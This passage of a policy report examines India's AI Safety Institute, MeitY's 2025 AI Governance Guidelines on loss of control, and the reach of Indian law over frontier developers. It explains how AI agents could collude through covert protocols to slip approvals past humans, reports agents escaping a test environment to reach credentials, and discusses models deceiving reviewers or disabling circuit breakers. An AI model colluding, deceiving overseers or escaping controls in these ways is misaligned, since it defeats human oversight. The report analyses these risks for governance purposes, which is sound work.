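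Some of this work could help with frontier risk. Machine unlearning might one day remove knowledge about making pathogens from a model, and research on generative AI security might show how users bypass a model's safeguards. But a developer would have to adopt the unlearning technique, and somebody would have to try the attacks on a frontier model. Neither Goel nor Ease My Prep lists a project to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Most of the named projects concern deployment harms, including deepfakes, which Indians already face.

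Funding for safety is very limited. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, contains the ministry's five-year budget for the Mission. Safe and Trusted AI receives Rs 20.46 crore (roughly two million US dollars), about 0.2% of the Rs 10,371.92 crore total. Overheads and contingencies receive five times as much, and start-up financing about 95 times as much.

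The institute also has to share this money with 13 research projects, which would receive an average of about Rs 1.6 crore each if they used all of it. The budget adds up to the total that the cabinet approved in March 2024, ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so officials probably did not have an institute in mind when they drew it up. They may have found money for one elsewhere since. MeitY's Guidelines recommend giving the institute "adequate resources" but name no sum, and the government has apparently not published a separate budget or staff count for it.

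The institute might also be able to use the Mission's shared computers, since MeitY wants developers and evaluators to have computing power for safety tests. This would help the institute closely examine models with public weights, which it could download without permission, but it would not give the institute access to an unreleased model on OpenAI's servers.

The institute has produced few results so far. In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had produced no AI safety benchmark of its own, according to Business Standard. Benchmarks are part of the first task that IndiaAI gave the institute, and Vatsa's university is involved in at least two of the funded projects, so his complaint carries some weight. Chaudhuri writes that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that a benchmark needs an institution that can test models against it, and that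 no Indian organisation exists solely to test the models that reach Indian users. The institute appears to have published no evaluation of a frontier model.

For now, CERT-In is doing more of the practical work on frontier risk. Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the agency held ten exercises in June and July 2026 on resisting cyberattacks that use frontier AI. About 1,470 people from 345 organisations, including banks, power companies and telecom providers, took part, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). The exercises should make those organisations harder to attack, but an institute with early access to new models could also help defenders learn what those models can do before their release.

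### What Britain did differently

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, almost two years before India's. It focused on the most capable models from the start. *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) describes it as a start-up inside government with flexible hiring. It had tested its first five models within about 14 months, while India had yet to advertise for a director 14 months after Vaishnaw's announcement.

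Britain's institute had no regulatory powers either, so India's lack of them cannot explain the difference. The British institute built a technical team that developers were willing to work with, and Chaudhuri notes that it now has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other companies. He considers it probably the most capable institute of its kind in the world. Britain did have the advantage that Google DeepMind is based in London. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the number of ChatGPT users in India is far larger than Britain's population.

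India could reasonably object that it never set out to copy the British model, and other governments have built their institutes differently. In 2024, according to Sahiba, the American institute was part of a standards agency and worked through a consortium of more than 280 organisations, which resembles India's network of partners. Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre. India's ministry could have moved quickly in the same way, by naming one established university laboratory as the institute on the day of the announcement and adding partners later.

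The delay also affects India's international role. MeitY's Guidelines call for the institute to represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but this doesn't establish that India has joined. India was not a party to the Seoul agreement that led to the network. If India is a member or becomes one, it will need test results to share, because such a network is meant for technical staff to compare methods and findings.

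India takes part in international technical work through CERT-In, which Prasada said had co-signed a French-led analysis of cyber risks to AI systems in February 2025. Chaudhuri points out that India also has a voice in most of the forums where AI standards are being developed, including working groups led by the United States and a new dialogue at the United Nations, but he argues that a voice without evidence "carries little weight". A government that has tested a model in Hindi and found a serious flaw can present that finding at these forums. A government without its own tests has to take other countries' findings largely on trust.

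### Indian languages and dangerous capabilities

From the start, the government has wanted the institute to work on Indian problems. IndiaAI promised research that would use Indian datasets and suit the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". Three months before the announcement, Sahiba had similarly argued that India should focus on how particular industries, such as healthcare and finance, use AI, and on harms that arise from its own languages and society. An Indian institute could then develop practices for other developing countries to follow.

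There are good reasons for this approach. A British or American tester is unlikely to notice that a chatbot gives poor medical advice in Bengali, or that it infers a person's caste from their surname. Millions of Indians could face such problems, and if an Indian institute doesn't look for them, perhaps nobody will. The Indian institute also has only a few million dollars, so it makes sense not to repeat work that a much better-equipped institute has already done. Chaudhuri thinks India has a chance to set benchmarks for countries whose languages and risks are "poorly reflected" in tests designed in London or San Francisco, but he warns that the opportunity won't last long.

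The objection to testing only for local harms is that the most dangerous abilities have little to do with local context. A model that can find a flaw in widely used banking software can find it whether the attacker writes in English or Marathi. An institute that ran only local tests might find no problem with such a model, and criminals could then use it to attack a hospital.

India will have to rely on Britain to test for these abilities for a while. But Britain chooses its tests to suit its own concerns, and it may be unable to share everything that companies tell it in confidence. Indian officials would also have no way of checking the results, and they could hardly send Britain AI systems meant for the armed forces. Chaudhuri fears that India will become a "rule-taker", and adds that its armed forces need trustworthy tests of the AI they are considering for uses that range from payroll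 to targeting.

Work on languages and work on dangerous capabilities also partly overlap, because safeguards can hold in one language and fail in another. A model might refuse to help with a pathogen when asked in English but give a full answer in Odia. A tester would need to know Odia to discover the problem, and enough biology to recognise that the answer was dangerous. Indian universities have people with both kinds of knowledge, so this task suits the partner cells unusually well.

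Testing in Indian languages might also be the institute's best way to get access to frontier models. A frontier developer already has British experts to test its models in English. It probably has far fewer people who can attack its safeguards in a dozen Indian languages, and India is its largest or second-largest market. The institute could begin with models already on sale, which it needs no special permission to test, and use good early results to support a request for the next model before release. That would take a director and a few capable testers, whom the institute could hire long before it had a cell in every state.

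## November 2025: what the Guidelines say about loss of control

The safety institute is one part of the Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran drafted them after reviewing more than 2,500 responses to the January report. The committee included Amlan Mohanty, whose paper on self-regulation had already raised the issue of loss of control.

Near the start of MeitY's Guidelines, the committee notes that some experts speculate that AI will outperform humans at work such as scientific research within a decade, and asks, "If that is a real possibility, what does it mean for AI governance?" The committee later discusses loss of control in three short passages: an item in a list of risks, a paragraph about AI agents, and half a page of remedies.

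### The fifth of six risks

In the part of the Guidelines on risk mitigation, MeitY's committee sorts the risks of AI into six categories:

1. malicious uses, such as deepfakes and the poisoning of training data
2. bias and discrimination, such as a hiring decision based on inaccurate data
3. transparency failures, such as training a system on personal data without consent
4. systemic risks, such as disruption to the supply of AI
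5. loss of control over AI systems, "which could disrupt public order and safety"
6. threats to national security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons

The committee explains how every kind of harm on the list might come about except loss of control, for which it gives only the result. A reader cannot tell whether the committee meant a runaway trading program or a model that copies itself to another company's servers. The ministers who met in Seoul 18 months earlier, including India's, were much more precise about how a model might evade oversight.

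Loss of control is also missing from the ten-point overview at the front of the document. The committee lists only the other five categories there: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It introduces them with "in general", so it may not have meant the list to be complete. The omission looks like an editing slip, because MeitY put loss of control back in an official summary in February 2026. But a regulator who read only the overview would not learn that the committee considered it a risk.

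An annex matches seven kinds of harm with the Indian laws that might apply to them. The harms include deepfake impersonation, misleading advertisements for AI services and discrimination in hiring. None involves a system that escapes its operators' control. The committee calls the list illustrative, but uses it to support its claim that existing laws can deal with many of the risks.

The Guidelines use the term "systemic risks" differently from the EU's AI Act, which could confuse readers who know European law. In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale danger from the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have extra duties. In the Guidelines, it means disruptions in the AI value chain (the businesses that supply chips, data, models and applications) caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. An Indian official who promises to tackle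 systemic risk might therefore mean a supply problem, such as a shortage of imported GPUs.

In its survey of foreign laws, the committee describes the EU's AI Act as sorting systems by risk level and imposing strict requirements on high-risk applications, but leaves out the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that India should borrow the Act's risk-based design for its own statute. If legislators copied only the part the committee describes, they would get rules for hiring software and medical devices, but none for frontier developers.

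### Agents that coordinate in secret

The most forward-looking passage in the Guidelines is about AI agents. The Guidelines say that agents already show "self-directed action and multi-agent collaboration", and that this may require India to rethink how it governs AI. They add that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or work together in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control".

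A covert protocol is a way of communicating that the people in charge don't know about or can't read. For example, a company might have one agent propose changes to its computer network and another check them. If the two agents developed a private shorthand, the first could signal the second to approve a change that a human would have refused. Each agent might look normal when examined alone, so a supervisor would have to notice that some of the messages between them had a second meaning.

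To guard against this, the committee wants monitoring standards, audit trails (records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did) and human involvement in critical decisions. These precautions are sensible, but an audit trail only helps if it includes the channel the agents use.

In July 2026, eight months after the Guidelines came out, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment. *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) reports that they collaborated through an external message board before accessing credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee deserves credit for anticipating this kind of problem, but its remedies are mostly for organisations that use AI after its release, and these agents escaped during their developer's own tests.

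### Human review and circuit breakers

Under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Control", MeitY's committee observes that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict. Its main remedy is to have a person at critical decision points who can review the system's output and override it before it causes harm.

Some systems act too fast for human oversight. The committee's example is high-speed algorithmic trading, in which a program may place many orders before anyone could read the first. For such systems, it suggests automated checks, built-in limits, and circuit breakers, which halt activity when it crosses a preset threshold. In critical sectors, it also wants regular monitoring and testing, audit trails, and procedures for reporting problems.

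These remedies work best in trading. A broker can set its program to stop after losing a certain amount in a minute. The loss is easy to measure, the limit is easy to write down, and the broker can turn the program off. Trading in India also has a regulator, SEBI, which applied its framework for retail algorithmic trading to all stockbrokers in April 2026, according to Mint.

The remedies fit other users of AI in critical sectors almost as well. An electricity company can require an engineer to approve any AI recommendation to disconnect a substation. It can also keep a log and test the system every month. But it can't find out whether the model's developer, a separate company usually based in another country, noticed signs of deception during training, or make the developer stop and investigate.

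On a generous reading, the passage could cover training. In the glossary, MeitY's committee defines a human in the loop as human expertise throughout a system's life, "particularly during training and deployment", and a decision to continue training a model after it has tried to leave its test environment is surely critical. But the definition gives the purpose as improving "system performance & reliability". A developer can have people improving a model's performance without any of them looking for dangerous behaviour.

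The remedies also work only if the system does not act against them. The committee does not discuss a model that deceives its reviewers or disables a check. Human review would do little good if the model gave the engineer a plausible but false reason for disconnecting the substation. A circuit breaker would fail if an agent could change the breaker's settings, much as the imaginary agent in the first section switched off a program that was slowing it down. To prevent this, a company has to keep the system from accessing its controls, and someone has to test whether the system tries to.

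The committee's references include a July 2025 RAND report on preparing for emergencies in which people lose control of AI, but the Guidelines contain no emergency plan. They do not say whom a power company should call if an AI system stopped obeying instructions, or who could order a data centre to disconnect the system.

At the end of the chapter, the committee recommended that India "require human oversight and other safeguards", especially in sensitive sectors that involve critical infrastructure. In its February summary, MeitY used the stronger word "mandating". Neither document is binding, so a regulator would have to turn the recommendation into a rule for its own industry. The committee did not say which regulator should do this or when. Its action plan has no item on loss of control, and the six measures in its practical guidance for industry do not include human oversight.

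### What the committee told regulators to put first

The committee also gave regulators general advice on when and how to act. Most of this advice makes them less likely to act on frontier models, though nearly every piece has an exception.

The best-known rule is to govern applications of AI through sector regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. Officials still defended it a year later, while drafting the consultation paper on a new law. In Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, an unnamed ministry official said regulators can be "a little tight" in critical sectors, "but if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

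That is a good reason not to impose heavy duties on all AI, but it doesn't justify leaving out frontier models, because a rule could apply only to the few companies that train them. A requirement to test only the most capable models for whether they can help someone make biological weapons would not burden a start-up in Pune that builds a crop-disease app. The start-up might even benefit, since it probably relies on one of those models and cannot test it properly itself.

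"Innovation over Restraint" is one of the seven principles, or sutras, on which the committee based the Guidelines. It adapted them from an RBI committee on AI in finance. The full wording is milder: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this favours innovation only when other considerations are equal. They aren't equal when a three-month delay would let testers find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But regulators have to know about a danger before they can weigh it, and the principle gives them no reason to look for one.

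The committee also tells regulators to prioritise measures against "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". This could mean that both the harm and the threat must already be present, which would exclude most catastrophic risk, or that any threat to life is enough, even one that has not yet hurt anybody. The second reading is natural, and the safety institute could use it to justify work on dangerous capabilities. However, MeitY shortens the advice to "mitigating real harms" in the executive summary, omitting the threat to life.

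Finally, the Guidelines advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as licences and mandatory approvals, "unless deemed necessary". This caution is understandable after the approval rule of March 2024, which lasted two weeks. Regulators could still impose lighter duties, such as sharing safety test results.

In December 2025, the government said in a Press Information Bureau release that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The text offers little support for this. The committee wrote that high-risk applications in fields such as health or finance "may require additional safeguards", but it did not define high risk or prohibit anything, including the release of a dangerous model.

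A determined regulator could use the exceptions to avoid following most of this advice. The bigger problem is that no existing regulator is responsible for frontier models. The RBI, for example, can decide that a threat to life justifies a binding rule, but that rule would apply to banks.

### Recorded harm as the basis for risk classes

The committee wants India to develop its own system for classifying AI risks, based on evidence of harm. Officials would collect the evidence in a national database of AI incidents. Regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases in a standard format, and the national database would draw on them. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report problems voluntarily, with protection for confidential information and without the threat of penalties. Analysts would then study which harms are common, what causes them and how AI contributes.

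There is a strong case for working this way. New rules cost money, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. A ministry that must cite evidence is less likely to copy a foreign law that doesn't suit India, or to regulate because of a frightening news story. Records can also reveal harms that officials have neglected. MeitY's committee was particularly worried about sexual deepfakes of women and about recommendation systems that exploit children's attention. If most reports concerned deepfakes, the government would know where to send investigators and money.

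The method works poorly for risks that are both unlikely and very large. For example, a hypothetical accident with a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, enough to make it a leading concern for any safety regulator. Yet the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). An official who consulted the database after a decade would most likely find no such accident, and might put the risk in the lowest class.

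A further difficulty is that AI systems keep changing, so a clean record for the models of 2025 is limited evidence about later models with new capabilities.

Nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or one in a million, which is a fair objection to regulating on the basis of this calculation alone. Officials can't tell from an empty database which estimate is closer to the truth either, but testing can at least partly help them find out. The committee may have meant its "empirical evidence of harm" to include test results, but it didn't say so.

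The Guidelines define an incident in two ways, which differ on whether near misses count. The main text uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to a specific harm". This includes accidents during development, which is useful, but excludes near misses. The glossary defines an incident as an event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". This would include a model that broke out of a test and was caught before it caused harm. Officials who build the database should use the glossary's definition, because near misses are the best evidence they could have about disasters that haven't happened.

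Ravindran and Geetha Raju ask in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (2025), which the committee cites, whether incident reporting could let people identify emerging and unforeseen risks "proactively". A database that included near misses and reports from abroad might make this possible, but complaints from Indian users alone probably would not, because the first warning about a frontier model is likely to come from its developer's laboratory.

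The action plan would also require officials to draw up risk classes before they had the evidence to base them on. The committee wants the risk classification and the groundwork for the database in the short term, but the database would open only in the medium term.

### How the committee answers the objection

The committee wrote that regulation struggles to keep up with AI, and proposed regular reviews so that the government could change course. It also recommended horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), scenario planning and simulation exercises. For example, a simulation could show officials, before any real incident, which agency would take charge if an AI agent spread from one bank's computers to another's.

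The committee also expected some rules to become stricter. Companies would first adopt voluntary codes, standards and audits. The government would encourage this with certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test new technology under supervision with some legal protection. "As the industry matures", regulators might make some of the voluntary measures compulsory. In the long term, India might pass new laws to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities".

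This is a reasonable answer, and events partly support it. In less than a year, the government went from rejecting an AI law to promising one, without waiting for a catastrophe in India and without an incident database. Ministers evidently learned from warnings and events elsewhere.

But the plan for making voluntary measures compulsory depends on how mature the industry is, and a young industry can produce a dangerous model. MeitY's committee also hoped that voluntary measures would provide evidence for binding rules, but most of that evidence would come from the companies that cooperate, and a developer that stayed away would provide none. The committee lists the G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI among its examples of voluntary commitments, which is the closest it comes to addressing frontier developers. It does not propose requiring any of them to sign the code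 to do business in India.

Ravindran's committee also noted the view of the RBI's AI committee that financial regulators should be tolerant of "first time/one-off aberrations". A bank whose lending model misjudges a few applicants can compensate them and correct the model. The same tolerance would make no sense for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because its first failure could be the catastrophe. Ravindran's committee left enforcement to each regulator and stressed preventing harm, so it didn't apply this leniency to AI in general, but it also didn't say where leniency should stop.

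### What exists a year later

The committee gave one deadline that might have mattered to companies. It suggested that MeitY could issue a timetable for complying with measures such as transparency reports, self-certification and changes to companies' terms of service, and gave a period of nine to twelve months. It is unclear whether the ministry was to publish the timetable or companies were to comply within that period, but on either reading it ended in early November 2026.

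The ministry has apparently not published such a timetable. Mint's 18 November review of the Guidelines' first year does not include one in its list of measures, and calls for more clarity on how the government will implement the Guidelines. The committee had only suggested a timetable, so the ministry did not break a promise. Vaishnaw still expects companies to do most of the work. In *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, Aryan quotes him as saying in October that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations".

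The government has done more about institutions, but the AI Governance and Economic Group, which MeitY set up in April 2026, differs in membership and purpose from the body the committee proposed.

The committee had wanted the government's principal scientific adviser to chair the group, with seats for the home and foreign ministries and for regulators such as the RBI, SEBI and TRAI. Instead, the IT minister chairs it and the scientific adviser is one of its ten members, according to Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy*. The home and foreign ministries and the regulators have no seats. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* says the regulators' absence has raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement is. It is odd to leave them out of the coordinating body, because the government's plan relies on them to govern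 AI.

For frontier risk, the foreign ministry's absence may matter more, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and India will often need those countries' governments' help to get information. The group does include a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, who could raise cyberattacks or weapons.

The group's duties still include studying emerging risks and gaps in the law. MeitY added economic tasks, such as planning how India will deploy AI over the next decade and assessing the effects on jobs. The group will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Vikaspedia lists the criteria as data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's capacity to adjust. The list doesn't include safety, so a dangerous model that met these criteria would still qualify for deployment. The terms of reference don't mention frontier models or loss of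 control.

Ravindran's membership gives the expert committee under the group some continuity with the Guidelines. MeitY's drafting committee had suggested including people with experience in national security and law enforcement. Business Standard lists the Data Security Council of India, an industry body that works on cybersecurity, among the members, but no police or intelligence official.

By June, the group was working on the risk framework that the committee had recommended. An official quoted in Business Standard's *On the anvil* said it would set parameters that "frontier AI development companies must follow when dealing with Indian users". Another said it would give the central government emergency powers to stop a particular AI tool or service. If the government does this, it will go well beyond the Guidelines. It will also need a law, because a framework cannot give officials powers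 that Parliament hasn't granted. The officials spoke anonymously, and the government appears not to have published the framework.

No national incident database seems to exist yet. MeitY's summary in February still listed one as a recommendation, and Mint's review does not mention one. TRAI has already drafted a duty for telecom companies to report serious AI failures, which Hindustan Times covers in *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). These reports could one day feed the national database. They would be compulsory, unlike the reports the drafting committee had in mind.

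MeitY has also proposed a way to make its guidance binding. Under draft changes to the rules for online platforms, intermediaries would have to follow the ministry's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk losing their safe harbour, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Each document would have to state its legal basis and the companies it covers. The existing Guidelines do neither, so the ministry would probably have to issue new ones. The changes would also do little to bind a frontier developer that isn't an intermediary. Consultation closed in May 2026, and the tracker still listed the changes as a draft in July.

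### The five questions applied to the text

The first section set out five questions for judging whether an instrument covers frontier risk. A search of the Guidelines gives fairly clear answers.

1. The committee does not single out models by capability or computing power. The word "frontier" appears only twice, once in a phrase about India's "next frontier of development" and once in a description of the experts the government should recruit. Computing power comes up as a resource that India needs more of, never as a sign that a model may be dangerous. The January draft had at least proposed voluntary commitments for "high capability/widely deployed systems". That wording is gone from the final text.

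2. Developers have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release. The committee does not mention biological or chemical weapons, although India had agreed in Seoul that AI might help people acquire them. It compares AI with biotechnology as a technology that people can use for good or ill, but does not consider what happens when someone combines the two. When it discusses testing, it is usually concerned with fairness, privacy or the effectiveness of safeguards. Companies may publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, if they choose to.

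3. Outsiders have no right to examine a model. The committee recommends audits by third parties as one of several voluntary ways for companies to show that they are behaving responsibly. It also wants the safety institute to test AI systems, but a developer could refuse the institute access. Companies should publish transparency reports and share the sensitive parts confidentially with "relevant regulators". A bank knows which regulator that is, whereas OpenAI could reasonably ask whom to write to.

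4. Reporting to the proposed database would be voluntary. IT ministry sources told reporters in September 2026 that existing rules on cyber incidents already oblige companies to report cases in which AI agents exceed their instructions, and that the ministry was tightening those rules, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). That duty comes from cybersecurity law and not from the Guidelines, and it would not obviously cover an agent that misbehaved on its developer's own computers without affecting anyone in India.

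5. Nobody can use the Guidelines to order a halt or withdrawal. The circuit breakers that the committee recommends belong to whoever runs the system, so an Indian stockbroker can stop its own trading program. If the fault lay in the model beneath the program, the broker could complain to the developer or stop using the model. The developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

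## What existing Indian law can require of a frontier developer

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that they rely on existing laws. He named the IT Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and rules for particular sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). So if anything stops a company from deploying a dangerous model in India, it has to be one of those laws.

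The Guidelines drafted for MeitY state more cautiously that existing laws could address "many of the risks" of AI. These laws clearly can address deepfakes and misleading advertisements. Whether they can address the risks from a foreign company that trains a dangerous model depends on what each law requires, whom it binds, and at what stage it applies.

### Seven harms, none of them catastrophic

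The seven harms in the committee's annex also include AI-generated sexual videos of children, training on personal data without consent, unlicensed use of copyright material in AI output, and manipulation of securities markets. None of the seven is catastrophic. Only the use of personal data clearly arises in training, and that harm comes from the data used, regardless of what the model can do afterwards.

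A longer annex on "current laws in India relevant to AI systems" includes several things that are not laws, such as a SEBI consultation paper, a voluntary telecom standard on fairness, and the recommendations of the RBI's AI committee. It also omits the Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2005, which is relevant to catastrophic risk because it criminalises building biological weapons or passing them to terrorists. A prosecutor could use the Act against an amateur who grows a virus with a model's help, but would struggle to use it against a developer who neither knew about him nor wanted to help.

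The committee acknowledged an "urgent need" to review the law for gaps. It gave the example of the statute against prenatal sex selection, because a model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. This is a real gap, but a review limited to such gaps would not cover frontier developers.

### How far the IT Act reaches

Section 1 of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* extends the Act to offences "committed outside India by any person". Section 75 requires the conduct to involve a computer or network located in India. A hacker in Minsk who breaks into a hospital's computers in Pune therefore commits an offence under the Act.

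But the Act's long territorial reach applies only to offences, and nothing in the Act makes it unlawful to train a model that can hack or to release one without testing it. That reach is therefore of very little use until a model has attacked something in India.

Under section 43, the victim of an attack can claim compensation from anyone who accessed a computer without permission. Section 66 makes the same conduct a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, if the intruder acted dishonestly or fraudulently. Section 43 also covers a person who gives someone else "any assistance" in gaining unlawful access. A victim could argue that a developer gave such assistance if its model found the flaw and wrote the attack code. The developer would reply that it had sold a general tool and that the criminal had evaded its safeguards. No Indian court appears to have ruled on this question.

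Under section 70, the government can declare a computer a "protected system" if it affects critical infrastructure. Anyone who breaks into one, or tries to, faces up to ten years in prison. In 2022, MeitY gave this status to parts of ICICI Bank's and HDFC Bank's systems. The status protects a computer from intruders, so giving it to a developer's training cluster would not help if the worry is that something might get out.

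Intermediary duties matter less to AI developers than the March 2024 advisory might suggest, because the penalty for neglecting them is losing safe harbour, which many developers probably never had. MeitY's committee recommended amending the Information Technology Act to clarify how its existing categories apply to AI developers.

Blocking is the closest the Act comes to a power to shut down a service. Under section 69A, the government can order intermediaries, including internet providers and app stores, to cut off public access to online information. If an intermediary refuses, its staff can go to prison for up to seven years. The government must act on one of several listed grounds, such as the security of the state or public order, but in an emergency it can block first and put the order before a review committee afterwards. It used this section in 2020 to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese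 apps, so officials know they can remove a very popular foreign service within days.

A model that was helping people attack the power grid would surely meet section 69A's security ground for blocking. But officials would need some reason to think the model was doing this, and the section gives them no right to find out what a model can do. Blocking also wouldn't stop attackers abroad or Indians who disguise their location.

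### What CERT-In can demand

CERT-In's powers are the most useful India now has over a frontier developer, but they cover only cybersecurity. The agency's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies to report 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing them, log the activity of all their computer systems, and keep the logs for 180 days.

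One of the 20 types is attacks or suspicious activity "affecting" AI systems, which would include the theft of a model's weights. If an AI system is the attacker, other items on the list apply, because unauthorised access is reportable whether a person or an AI system gained it. But the list doesn't cover a model that deceives its testers or turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The IT ministry sources said that companies must already report agents that exceed their instructions, but this is true only of agents that also do something on the list, such as breaking into a computer.

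CERT-In did not say in the directions whether they bind a company with no office in India. According to Conventus Law, CERT-In's later guidance tells companies that serve Indian users from abroad to name a contact person for the agency, and allows them to store their logs outside India if they produce them on request. However, CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* carries a note that it "is not a legal document", which a foreign company could cite if it wanted to resist complying.

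Section 70B lets CERT-In call for information from companies "and any other person" to carry out its functions, which include forecasting cybersecurity incidents. In its 2022 directions, CERT-In gave itself the power to demand information or action for "protective and preventive" purposes, in near real time if necessary. On a plain reading, CERT-In could ask OpenAI for the results of its tests of a model's hacking abilities before the model launches, and could order a developer to close an attacker's account during an attack.

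There are good objections to reading the section so broadly. Parliament wrote it with breaches in mind, and judges tend to interpret provisions that carry a prison sentence narrowly. A developer could also cite section 75 and argue that refusing to answer questions about an unreleased model in California involves no computer in India. That argument is weaker if the company serves Indian users, as the largest developers already do. MeitY could test the broad reading now, without a new law, by having CERT-In send a developer a written request for information. Even if the developer answered fully, CERT-In would have no power to delay the launch and no basis for asking about biological weapons.

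Anyone who ignores CERT-In can be imprisoned for up to a year, fined, or both. Parliament raised the maximum fine from Rs 1 lakh to Rs 1 crore (about $100,000), according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Jan Vishwas Act Amends Provisions Of The IT Act* (2024). Trilegal's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023) dates the changes to 30 November 2023. The fine would barely affect a frontier developer, but the prison term could frighten its employees in India, who may have had no say in what the company trained.

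### Data protection and consumer law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to companies that process data abroad in order to offer goods or services to people in India. The maximum fine is Rs 250 crore, for failing to secure personal data, which is 250 times the maximum for ignoring CERT-In during a cyberattack. If a company has been penalised at least twice, the Data Protection Board can advise the government to block its service.

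These are real powers, but they protect only people's data. A developer could remove every Indian's name from its training set, comply fully with the Act, and still produce a model that can plan an attack on a dam. The Act also exempts information that people have made public themselves, which makes up much of what developers collect from the internet. The rules MeitY issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare, so most duties were not due to start until May 2027.

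Under section 20 of the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, the Central Consumer Protection Authority can order a company to withdraw services that are "dangerous, hazardous or unsafe". It must first investigate and find that the company violated consumers' rights or traded unfairly. Free services fall outside the Act, and many Indians use ChatGPT without paying. More importantly, the Act protects the buyer. A customer who pays for a chatbot and gets the help he wants with a pathogen has no complaint about the service, and the people he might infect are not its consumers.

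The Authority could act against a developer that advertised a model as safe when the developer's own tests showed otherwise, but it would have to see the tests to prove this.

### Banks and telecom companies as buyers

MeitY's committee relied most on the powers of sector regulators. These regulators can tell a bank or telecom company what to do before it uses a model, while most of the IT Act applies later. The RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework requires banks to have board-approved policies, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and the committee considers that these requirements extend to services that use AI. SEBI has a similar framework for stock exchanges and brokers. In telecommunications, TRAI's October 2026 draft would add AI-specific duties.

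None of these rules binds the developer directly, but the RBI can influence it through banks' contracts. The RBI's 2023 directions on outsourced IT require those contracts to let the bank audit a supplier and the RBI inspect it. If a bank's use of a frontier model counts as outsourcing, the bank should in theory be able to ask how the developer tests the model. But the directions may not apply to a standard subscription, or the developer may offer every customer the same terms. Any audit by a bank would also cover only what can go wrong at a bank.

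The table lists these powers along with copyright law, the basis for the only Indian ruling so far on how a foreign company trained its models.

| Power | Trigger | Who must comply | Sanction | When it applies to a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Act, sections 43 and 66 | Unauthorised access to a computer in India | The intruder, and arguably anyone who assists | Compensation; up to three years in prison if dishonest or fraudulent | After harm |
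| IT Act, section 70 | Access, or an attempt, to a protected system | The intruder; the system's owner has security duties | Up to ten years in prison for the intruder | During or after an attack |
| IT Act, section 79 | Unlawful content from users | Intermediaries | Loss of protection from liability | After release, if at all |
| IT Act, section 69A | Threat to state security, public order or another listed interest | Intermediaries, such as internet providers | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | Usually after release |
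| CERT-In's reporting and log rules | One of 20 types of incident (reports); operating computer systems (logs) | Companies, data centres, intermediaries and government bodies | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to Rs 1 crore, or both | After an incident |
| CERT-In's orders | A need for information or action on cybersecurity | The same bodies and "any other person" | The same | After an incident; arguably before release |
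| Data protection law | Use of personal data linked to services in India | The company that decides how to use the data | Up to Rs 250 crore | In training, but only for the data |
| Consumer law | Unsafe service or misleading claim | Companies selling to consumers | Withdrawal order, fines | After release |
| Bank and telecom rules | Use of technology by a regulated company | The bank or telecom company | The regulator's penalties | Before that company uses the model, and after failures |
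| Copyright law | Copying protected work | The developer | Injunction, damages | In training, but only for the copying |

### What the Delhi High Court decided in ANI v OpenAI

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had used its reports to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced the reports in its answers. OpenAI objected that the court lacked jurisdiction, citing its San Francisco terms of use and the fact that training had taken place abroad (Kaur 2026, *ANI v. OpenAI*).

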